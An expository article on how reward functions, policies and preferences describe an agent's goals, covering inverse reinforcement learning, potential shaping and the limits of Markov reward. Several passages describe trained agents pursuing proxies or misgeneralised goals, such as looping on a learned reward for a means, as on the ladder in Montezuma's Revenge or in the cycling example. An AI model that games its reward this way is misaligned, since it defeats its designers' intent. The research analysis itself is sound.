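# Rewards, policies and preferences as descriptions of an agent's goals, and what behaviour can tell us about them

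## What rewards, policies and preferences are

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. People who want to predict or build an agent usually want to know its goal, which can be described in several ways. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from numerical scores, uses a reward function. Economics uses preferences. Another option is to describe the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts, instead. These descriptions are closely related but not interchangeable.

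A delivery robot leaves its depot every morning with one parcel and always goes down Mill Street, although Canal Street leads to the same customer. We could describe its goal as a reward, where the robot gets ten points for a delivery and acts to get as many points as it can. We could also describe it as a policy of turning into Mill Street at the depot, turning left at the end, and stopping at the door. Or we could describe it as a preference, where the robot ranks an early delivery above a late one, and a late one above none. All three descriptions fit every morning that anyone has watched, but they no longer all imply the same behaviour once Mill Street closes or the customer moves house.

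### Policy, reward and value

The standard set-up divides the world into the agent and its *environment*. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, which covers everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as where a delivery robot is and whether it still has the parcel. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment, including parts of the robot itself, such as its motors and battery. The calculation of the reward also counts as environment, even if a chip inside the robot performs it.

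A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state, including states the robot has never been in. Watching the robot every morning for a month therefore shows only a small part of its policy. A policy doesn't specify how the action is chosen, so a table with one line per street corner and a program that searches a map each morning can implement the same policy.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or transition: here, 10 for handing over the parcel and 0 for everything else. The theory does not model the agent as grabbing the largest number within reach. It models the agent as maximising a sum over time, usually one in which later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the return from now on is

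G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and so on. Mill Street takes three steps, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

"Ten points per delivery" is an incomplete description of a goal without a rule for adding up rewards over time, including a discount factor γ. With γ = 1, a route of three steps and a route of three hundred both return 10, so the description gives no reason to prefer the short one. With γ = 0, only the next step's reward counts, so the robot has no reason to leave the depot.

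*Value* is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state onward under a given policy. The robot earns nothing for reaching the corner just before the customer's door, but the corner's value is 10 because the delivery is one step away. When chance affects the outcome, value is an average weighted by probability. Suppose that Canal Street crosses a lift bridge, which the robot cannot see from the depot. The robot delivers on its second step if the bridge is down, for a return of 9, but has to go around if it is up and delivers on its sixth, for about 5.9. If the bridge is down on half the mornings, the value of taking Canal Street is about 7.45, and Mill Street is the better choice.

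An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats, whatever the starting state. Taking Mill Street is optimal with these numbers, but if the bridge is down on more than about 71% of mornings, taking Canal Street becomes optimal, even though no reward has changed. An observer who thought the robot's goal was to use Mill Street would wrongly conclude that its goal had changed.

### Preferences

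A *preference ordering* ranks one option above another or ranks the two equally. Economists usually require it to be complete, so that it covers every pair, and transitive, so that it contains no cycles.

The choice of which options to rank is less obvious. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses histories, the full sequences of what an agent observes and does, together with lotteries over histories. This keeps the goal separate from the environment, because the ranking covers all conceivable histories and the environment limits which of them the agent can bring about. A policy and an environment together give each history a probability, so the ranking of lotteries also gives a ranking of policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length of history onward, the lottery it produces over histories of each length is at least as good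 as the other's.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a designer who has a task in mind for a learning system. They offer three accounts of what a task could be:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed number of steps.

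Naming only the best policy leaves the other policies unranked. Their example is a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but by that standard an agent that walks straight into the fire and an agent that never leaves the starting square are equally wrong. A designer would normally care about the difference. The delivery company, for example, would prefer a slow robot to one that ends up in the canal.

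"Preference" can also mean a mental state that helps to cause choices. A ranking that fits somebody's choices may or may not correspond to such a state.

### How the three fit together

A reward function *represents* a ranking of policies in a given environment when the higher-ranked policy always has the higher expected return. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, then outcomes can be assigned numbers (a *utility function*) so that ranking lotteries by their average utility reproduces the preferences. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

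A single reward therefore means very little. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the form of a sentence and preferences over policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only in combination with other rewards, a rule for adding them up, and the resulting ranking of policies. Ten points per parcel and a thousand points per parcel differ in form but mean the same thing. The form can still matter in practice. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to eat out less or, almost equivalently, to cook at home more. The second version is easier to plan from, because the person can start with a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid.

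A *planner* is any process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner produces an optimal policy, but one that stops early or makes mistakes produces a different policy from the same rewards. A reward function represents a ranking, a planner turns that function into a policy for a particular environment, and an observer sees a small sample of the resulting behaviour. Anyone who wants to infer the ranking from that sample has to work backwards through every one of these steps.

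Describing an agent's goals can be useful even when its policy already fixes what it does, partly because goals combine in a way that policies do not. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the same large cheese and a small pink one in another. Each goal has its own best route. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both of the small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three.

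### Expressing a goal and identifying one

Whether a certain kind of description can *express* an agent's goal is a different question from whether someone who sees only the agent's behaviour can *identify* the correct description, though the two are easy to confuse.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the question of expression, whether a reward function can convey a task, with Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximises reward. What Alice's task is and whether any reward function would convey it to Bob are separate questions, and Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as an answer to the second. Identification instead starts from what an agent does and looks for the reward behind it, which is the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe its classical aim as finding the reward function that a demonstrator is optimising, or often only a class of equivalent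 functions that contains it.

Whether a reward function can express a goal and whether an observer can identify that goal are separate questions. Ten points per delivery may express the robot's goal perfectly well, but an observer on Mill Street could not single it out, because many other reward functions would make the robot take the same route. If Alice gave a complete list of the policies she accepts, there would be nothing left to identify, but it would still be an open question whether any reward function favours exactly those policies. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the conjecture that maximising cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals, is about expression, so even if it is true, it doesn't give an observer a way to find the right reward.

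### What training rewards and what the trained system pursues

So far, "reward" has been part of a description of an agent's goals. Engineers also use the word for the *training reward*, the number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a system. The trained system does not necessarily pursue this reward.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the policy in response to scores. One common type makes an action more likely if a better score than usual followed it, and less likely if a worse one did. The policy remains when this procedure stops, so the robot will still turn into Mill Street after the engineers switch the scoring off. A language model's policy is the network with its final settings, plus the rule for picking the next piece of text from the probabilities the network computes. Researchers routinely call such trained systems "agents", but this is a convention of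 the field, not evidence that the system plans or represents an aim.

The system's behaviour can diverge from the designer's wishes at more than one point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a divergence that arises at the start, when the reward is specified. A reward function r* represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, but these are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, r̂, that only approximates them. For example, the delivery company wants its parcels intact and on time, but a proxy might reward the agent whenever the scanner at the door registers that something arrived. Bowling and colleagues call a goal "subjective" when the agent maximising it also holds the preferences, and "objective" when the preferences belong to a designer.

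The finished policy can also diverge from the training reward, even when that reward is exactly what the designer wanted. Suppose every customer during training lived at the end of Mill Street. A robot that heads for the customer and a robot that heads for the end of Mill Street would have earned the same scores, so the designer cannot tell from the scores which of the two the algorithm has produced.

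*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures what a trained agent pursues by placing it in an environment with two objects and recording how often it ends the episode at one, at the other, or at neither. These frequencies make up the agent's "preference function". The paper then looks for a rule that predicts the preference function from the training pipeline as accurately as possible. Such a rule is needed because trained agents don't simply prefer whatever their training scored highly. The proposed rule assumes a small number of hidden variables that shift as training pushes the policy towards higher reward. Because the preferences here are choice frequencies, they don't by themselves show what inside the agent produced them.

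The word "goal" is ambiguous largely because it can mean either a target state or a success metric. A *target state* is a state of the world that the agent's actions work towards, such as the parcel at the door. A *success metric* is a quantity that measures how well things are going, such as the points. Either can reasonably be called a goal, because agents typically come to pursue target states through a learning process that optimises a metric. Once training is over, the robot may have only the target state left. A system that keeps learning needs both, because it needs a common measure to weigh a street it knows to be good against the chance that an untried one is better.

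This distinction is separate from the one between ends and means. If the robot stops at a charging point on the way, the charging point is also a target state, but only as a means to making the delivery. Expected utility theory merges target and metric, because utility both represents the agent's ranking of outcomes and is the quantity to maximise. This is harmless if we take the preferences as given, but becomes a problem when we ask how the agent came to have them.

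### Two views of what it is to have a goal

None of these definitions settles what makes it true that an agent has a goal. *Interpretationism* holds that for an agent to have a goal is for the attribution of that goal to predict and explain its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) traces the corresponding view of belief and desire to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *Realism* about goals holds that an agent has a goal only if it has an internal state that plays a certain causal role, whatever its outward behaviour. Representationalism, which in that paper's words looks for belief and desire "inside the head", is a view of this type. A robot that looks up its turns in a table and a robot that searches a map for the customer's door may behave identically in every possible situation. The interpretationist will then attribute the same goals to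 both, but the realist may not.

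## One route through a corridor, many possible rewards

Ten points per parcel was one of many rewards that fit the delivery robot's route. We can write out the alternatives in full for a smaller example, a corridor of three cells numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 1 and chooses left or right at each step. If it chooses left in cell 1, a wall keeps it where it is. Entering cell 3, the exit, ends the run. The agent always chooses right and exits in two steps.

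The natural explanation is an *exit reward* of 10 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, cell 2 has a value of 10 and cell 1 has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and choosing right is optimal in both. But the same policy is also optimal under each of these rewards:

- The *zero reward* is 0 for every move. Every policy then returns 0, so every policy is optimal, including this one.
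- The *doubled reward* is 20 for reaching the exit. Any other positive multiple would do as well, because it multiplies every policy's return by the same number.
- The *shaped reward* is 4.5 for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, 5 for reaching the exit, and −5 for moving back from cell 2 to cell 1. The value of cell 1 is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before.
- The *direction reward* is 1 for choosing right and −1 for choosing left, with nothing extra for the exit.

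Now suppose the exit is in cell 1, there is a wall to the right of cell 3, and the agent starts in cell 2. With the exit reward, the doubled reward or the shaped reward, the agent goes left and is out in one step. A calculation below confirms this for the shaped reward. With the direction reward, the agent goes right and then pushes against the wall forever, earning 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The zero reward gives no prediction.

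These predictions assume that the 10 points belong to the exit. If they belong to cell 3, the agent goes right. We could not tell which was true from the agent's behaviour in the original corridor, just as we could not tell from the training scores whether the robot was heading for the customer or for the end of Mill Street.

### The set of rewards that fit a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the agent's action must return at least as much as any other action would if the agent went back to its policy afterwards. Call the reward for choosing right p in cell 1 and q in cell 2, and the reward for choosing left w in cell 1 and u in cell 2. In the original corridor, cell 2 has a value of q and cell 1 has a value of p + 0.9q, so always choosing right is optimal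 if

- in cell 2, q ≥ u + 0.9(p + 0.9q), which simplifies to 0.19q ≥ u + 0.9p;
- in cell 1, p + 0.9q ≥ w + 0.9(p + 0.9q), which simplifies to 0.1p + 0.09q ≥ w.

All five rewards satisfy both conditions, as do many other choices of the four unknown numbers. The conditions are linear inequalities, so any weighted average of two rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them. For example, we could mix the exit reward and the direction reward in any proportion, and the agent would still walk right.

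This result holds only if the agent is perfectly optimal and the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy in every state. Ng and Russell also assumed that the reward depends only on the state, though the same test works for rewards attached to moves. To choose one reward from the set, they suggested the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such rules as heuristics. These rules produce a usable answer but add no evidence about which reward the agent has.

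### Potential shaping

The shaped reward comes from a general recipe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with 0 for any state that ends the run. Then change the reward for each move from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor. In the corridor the potentials are 0, 5 and 0. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 therefore earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, leaving through the exit earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, and moving back to cell 1 earns 0 + 0 − 5 = −5.

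The agent cannot exploit the extra 4.5 by walking back and forth. A round trip from cell 1 earns 4.5 and then −5, which the discount reduces to −4.5, so the total is zero. Over a whole run, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that every run from a state s loses exactly Φ(s). Every route out of cell 2 therefore loses 5, which lowers the cell's value from 10 to 5 but leaves the ranking of routes unchanged.

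This also holds after the exit moves to cell 1. From cell 2, going left at once returns 10 − 5 = 5, while a detour through cell 3 returns 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. The potential of the exit has to be 0 because the agent never leaves that state, so no later step would cancel a nonzero potential there. If the exit in the original corridor had a potential of −20, the last step would earn 10 − 18 − 5 = −13, and the agent would do better to stay inside forever.

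In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. An observer of perfectly optimal agents therefore cannot detect shaping by changing the layout, as long as the discount factor and the potential of each state stay the same. The paper also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, adding anything else to the reward may change which policies are optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by treating shaping as a gradient, like the differences in height along a path.

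Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the plain rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. If those initial estimates incorporate the potentials, both learners make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies they behave identically. A learner that seems to be rewarded for reaching cell 2 may instead have started with a high estimate of that cell's value.

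### What noisy choices and comparisons add

Skalse and colleagues ask, for several kinds of data, which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, even with an unlimited supply. For optimal behaviour, the answer depends on how the agent handles ties. If it sometimes takes every action that is tied for best, an agent with the zero reward would sometimes go left, so consistently walking right rules out the zero reward but still fits the direction reward.

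Imperfect agents can reveal more. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's return minus the best available return, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones. In cell 2 of the original corridor, going right returns 10 and going left returns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With β = 1, the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.9)), or about 87%. The same calculation for the other rewards gives these figures, next to what a perfect agent does after the exit has moved:

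| Reward | Goes right from cell 1 | Goes right from cell 2 | Perfect agent's first move after the exit moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 71% | 87% | Left |
| Zero | 50% | 50% | No prediction |
| Doubled | 86% | 98% | Left |
| Shaped | 71% | 87% | Left |
| Direction | 77% | 57% | Right |

An observer could now rule out three of the four alternatives to the exit reward without moving anything. The shaped reward remains possible because shaping lowers the return of every action in a state by the same amount, so the differences between those returns don't change.

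However, the observer must know β, because an agent with the doubled reward and β = 0.5 would produce exactly the same percentages as one with the exit reward and β = 1. The agent's mistakes must also have this particular form, and agents that err systematically are a harder case.

A Boltzmann-rational policy also doesn't determine how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results. Suppose the floor is slippery and choosing right sometimes leaves the agent where it was. Only the average reward for choosing right affects its behaviour, so raising the reward for slipping and lowering the reward for moving could leave its behaviour unchanged. Behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards for impossible moves at all. The agent can't jump from cell 1 to cell 3, so it would behave the same way whether that jump were worth 1,000 or −1,000. The difference would affect its behaviour if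 someone installed a slide between the two cells.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. When an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can assign any average reward to that action there. This holds only if the reward can depend on the state the action leads to, and not just on the current state and the action. The result matters much less to someone who wants a good policy for the original environment, because most of the data sources the researchers study, including all of the noisy policies, are sufficient to find one.

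Data can also come from a judge who compares pieces of behaviour, such as a single step from cell 1 to cell 2 and no step at all. Under the exit reward both are worth 0, so a noisy judge picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward the step is worth 4.5, and with β = 1 the judge picks it about 99% of the time. This comparison distinguishes two rewards that give the same optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies in the corridor. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour determine the reward for every possible move. Comparing only complete runs from the starting states leaves some shaping undetected.

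A judge who never makes mistakes provides less information than one who sometimes does. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of two pieces, while the frequency of mistakes also reveals how far apart they are. Inferring that distance from mistakes requires noise that follows the Boltzmann form exactly, unlimited data, and a judge who counts only the rewards *within* each piece.

### Observing the agent in more than one environment

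Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward. *Representational unidentifiability* covers differences that no experiment could reveal, such as the unit of reward or a constant added to every state's reward. They also include the zero reward here, since it fits every policy in every environment. *Experimental unidentifiability*, which more experiments can remove, covers rewards that fit what the agent has done so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

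Adding a constant is harmless only if the agent receives it forever. If every step in the original corridor gave the agent an extra reward of 2, and this extra reward stopped once it left, leaving from cell 2 would return 12 but staying would return 20, so the agent would never leave. Amin and Singh avoid this problem because their environments never end. Their list omits potential shaping because they consider only rewards that depend on the state, whereas shaping depends on the states before and after a move, unless every potential is equal and shaping just adds a constant.

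In one example experiment, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, which suggests that x is rewarding. But another square, y, might have a smaller reward, which the agent collects on its way to x whenever the detour adds no steps. The agent's route in this maze fits both explanations. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which gives the experimenter a way to compare the two rewards.

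An experimenter who can build any environment at all can measure every state's reward to any chosen precision:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice reveals which of the two has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar process finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to either the worst state or the best.
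3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at a 30% chance of the worst state, the reward is 0.7 on a scale where the worst state has 0 and the best has 1.

One environment can include many of these tests at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But the method requires an optimal agent whose reward stays the same throughout, and very few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely.

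Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter who can change a 10-by-10 grid only by building walls. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1, and the rest have 0. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, half the largest reward. They propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible in the worst case, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

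Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get by with two observed policies, but they need a different kind of agent. Theirs is *entropy-regularised*, meaning that it maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. It resembles the Boltzmann-rational agent, except that it also takes its own future randomness into account. For such an agent, an observer can pick any value function v and find exactly one reward that fits both v and the observed policy π:

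f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ is the weight on randomness, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The corridor has four unknown rewards, two for each cell before the exit. The policy supplies two probabilities, one for each cell, so the values of cells 1 and 2 remain free. The terms in v have the same form as potential shaping, with v in place of −Φ.

Cao and colleagues say the problem arises because each choice combines an immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Changing the agent's discount factor can separate the two. Suppose a more impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, has the same exit reward or shaped reward as before. If it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it goes right from cell 1 about 92% of the time with the exit reward and about 97% with the shaped reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the figure was 71% for both. The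 potentials cancelled in that case only because the recipe used the agent's own discount factor.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent's policy under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. Roughly, "sufficiently different" means that no change in the two value functions could cancel out across both cases. The reward must depend only on the state and action and be the same in both cases. The observer must also know both policies in full, how both environments work, both discount factors and λ. Knowing λ fixes the unit of reward, so Cao and colleagues can recover the scale, which Amin and Singh cannot. If the two cases are barely different enough, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

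### When a means looks like an end

People who judge a piece of behaviour often consider where it leads as well as the rewards within it. Someone who wants the agent out of the corridor will probably prefer a clip that ends in cell 2 to one that ends in cell 1, because cell 2 is closer to the exit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learning algorithm wrongly treats this kind of preference as a reward.

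Suppose we conclude that reaching cell 2 is worth 3 points in itself, on top of the 10 for the exit. An agent in cell 2 can then leave for 10 points or shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever for about 14.2, so it never leaves. By the first inequality above, anything over about 2.1 points causes this. The shaped reward gave 4.5 points for the same step without causing the problem, but it also took away 5 for stepping back.

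Marklund and colleagues construct a case in which a much smaller mistake is disastrous. An agent waits in a state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state, the means, which has a reward of −1 for each step there. From there it can move to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the waiting state. The agent maximises its average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

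Now suppose the learned reward for the means is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying at the means earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns only about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its average true reward is then −1, the lowest of any policy. With these numbers, a learned reward of 1 for the means, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

More generally, they consider learned rewards that mix the true reward with the value function. The agent ends up with the worst possible outcome for some settings of M and ε, however small the value function's share. They also show how a standard method can produce such a reward. The method assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards within them. If people also add the value of the state in which each clip ends, the method learns the value function plus a constant, given enough comparisons of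 single-step clips.

These theorems concern a three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect problems where the agent can rarely revisit the rewarding states but can easily revisit the states that lead to them. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

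Engineers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell trace well-known failures of this kind to rewards that do not come from a potential. A reward derived from a potential would have cancelled the gain from each approach when the cyclist rode away.

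Marklund and colleagues also describe Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant can't learn which by watching more of the same dinners. But it could offer her an ice cream that she believes is just as healthy as the vegetables. This would separate the food from its purpose, just as moving the exit separated the exit from the right-hand side. If she takes the ice cream, the assistant has good reason to think that the vegetables were a means to health, and it can stop cooking more of them.

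## A two-choice task that no reward function can express

Many rewards fit the agent's policy in the corridor, but some tasks fit no reward at all. For example, an agent alternates between a front room and a back room whatever it does, and in each room it turns left or right. Its task is to always turn the same way, either left in both rooms or right in both.

A policy specifies one turn for each room, so there are four policies. LR means left in the front room and right in the back room, and the other names follow the same pattern. To express the task, a reward function has to give both LL and RR higher returns than LR and RL.

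Suppose the agent starts in the front room, has a discount factor of 0.9, and earns 1 for each left turn and 0 for each right turn. LL then returns 10, LR about 5.26, RL about 4.74 and RR 0, so one good policy comes first and the other comes last. No other choice of rewards succeeds either. To see why, split each policy's return into the part it earns in the front room, f, and the part it earns in the back room, b. Turning left in the front room contributes the same amount, f(L), whatever the agent does in the back room. Therefore:

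LL + RR = [f(L) + b(L)] + [f(R) + b(R)]

LR + RL = [f(L) + b(R)] + [f(R) + b(L)]

Both lines add up the same four numbers, so the totals are equal. But if both good policies beat both bad ones, the first total would have to be larger. Changing the discount factor changes f and b, but the totals stay equal. Letting the reward depend on the next room doesn't help, because the next room is always the other one.

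Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must turn a different way in each room, and the same sums rule it out. They also consider a more lenient task that accepts every policy except RR. If LL, LR and RL must all have the same return, RR has that return too, so no reward function can express the task. But if acceptable policies may have different returns, a reward of 1 for each left turn works, because their returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 are all above RR's return of 0. No reward function can express "always turn the same way" under either standard.

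### Rewards with a memory

Now let the reward also depend on the previous turn. The agent earns 1 whenever it repeats its last turn and 0 otherwise, including on its first turn. LL and RR both return 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while LR and RL return 0.

We could get the same result by adding the previous turn to the state, so that "front room, last turned left" and "front room, last turned right" become different states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest this kind of fix for goals that depend on the past. A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a *Markov* reward, and whether a task has one depends on what we include in the state. Here, the room alone is enough to predict where the agent will go next, but we also need the previous turn to judge whether its next turn is good.

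Storing one turn takes little memory, but a reward that could depend on the agent's whole history would be much harder to learn, because the number of possible histories in these rooms doubles with every turn.

There are also other ways to write the task down. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Two of them suit the two rooms:

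- A *reward machine* has a few internal states that track what has happened and determine which rewards apply. Here it only has to track the last turn.
- *Linear temporal logic* uses statements that are true or false of a whole run, such as "always left, or always right". A policy's score is the probability that the statement comes true.

An agent that turns left 99% of the time in both rooms scores about 8.8 out of a possible 9 with the reward machine, but 0 with the logical statement, because in an endless run it will eventually turn right. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 formalisms is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

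### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel and colleagues tested a precise version of it with their three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes some task, in some environment, that no Markov reward expresses. The two-room example provides such a case for all three kinds.

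A more natural example is a robot that has to go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and the robot's position doesn't reveal that.

No Markov reward can express a task that accepts two policies but none of the intermediate ones, which is the structure these examples share. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in a single state can improve it. Repeating this leads from any acceptable policy to an optimal one, and every policy along the way must also be acceptable, because each is better than the one before. But LL and RR differ in both rooms, so every path between them goes through LR or RL, which the task rejects.

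The same reasoning gives a practical test. The designer lists every unacceptable policy that differs from at least one acceptable policy in a single state, then only has to check that every acceptable policy beats every policy on that list. Abel and colleagues turn these checks into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving it either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The same method can also be used to find one reward that works in several environments. Sometimes there is none, even though the task has a suitable reward in each environment.

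To estimate how often rewards fail, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, which had four states and three actions by default. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other, and less common when they were allowed to have different returns. So failures also occur outside contrived examples, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they affect tasks that people care about, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random.

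Another experiment used the grid with a goal square and a fire square, and made the agent slip sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. A learner with the reward most designers would have written, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different policies. The linear program found a suitable reward, and a learner using it quickly learned an acceptable policy.

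### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They started from preferences over histories and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility. We can then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences also meet a fifth condition. The discount factor in their theorem can vary from step to step.

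*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. A judge who values both justice and mercy may have no view about which of two sentences is better. This differs from finding them equally good, because in that case a slight improvement to either sentence would make the judge prefer it.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. Suppose a tenant takes the cheaper of two flats unless the other is at least five square metres larger. Offered flats of 60, 57 and 54 square metres, each cheaper than the last, the tenant prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal contains such a cycle, and in this case it is easy to agree that the tenant should revise the rule.

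*Independence* means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better. Goals with a limit can break this condition. Suppose the delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible, but no more than one broken parcel per day on average. A careful plan delivers 50 parcels a day and breaks one, while a fast plan delivers 80 and breaks two, so the company prefers the careful plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot goes out. The careful plan then averages 25 deliveries and half a breakage, and the fast plan averages 40 deliveries and one breakage. Both plans are now within the limit, so the company prefers the fast one.

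Caution about risk can have the same effect. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) illustrates this with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The only difference in the second choice is that both options have an 89% chance of nothing in place of an 89% chance of a million.

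*Continuity* requires a break-even point: if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third must be exactly as good as the second. Suppose the company could also choose a slow plan, which delivers 30 parcels and breaks none. It prefers the careful plan to the slow plan, and the slow plan to the fast plan. But any chance of the fast plan, however small, pushes the average above one breakage, so every gamble between the careful and fast plans is worse than the slow plan. The careful plan alone is better than the slow plan, so there is no break-even point.

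The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The earlier step can weaken the preference between A and B or remove it, but it can't reverse it. "Always turn the same way" requires a reversal. After a left turn in the front room, turning left in the back room is better than turning right, and after a right turn it is worse.

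Bowling and colleagues also describe an agent that cares about the variance of its total reward. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Again, the better choice depends on what happened before. If the agent dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1.

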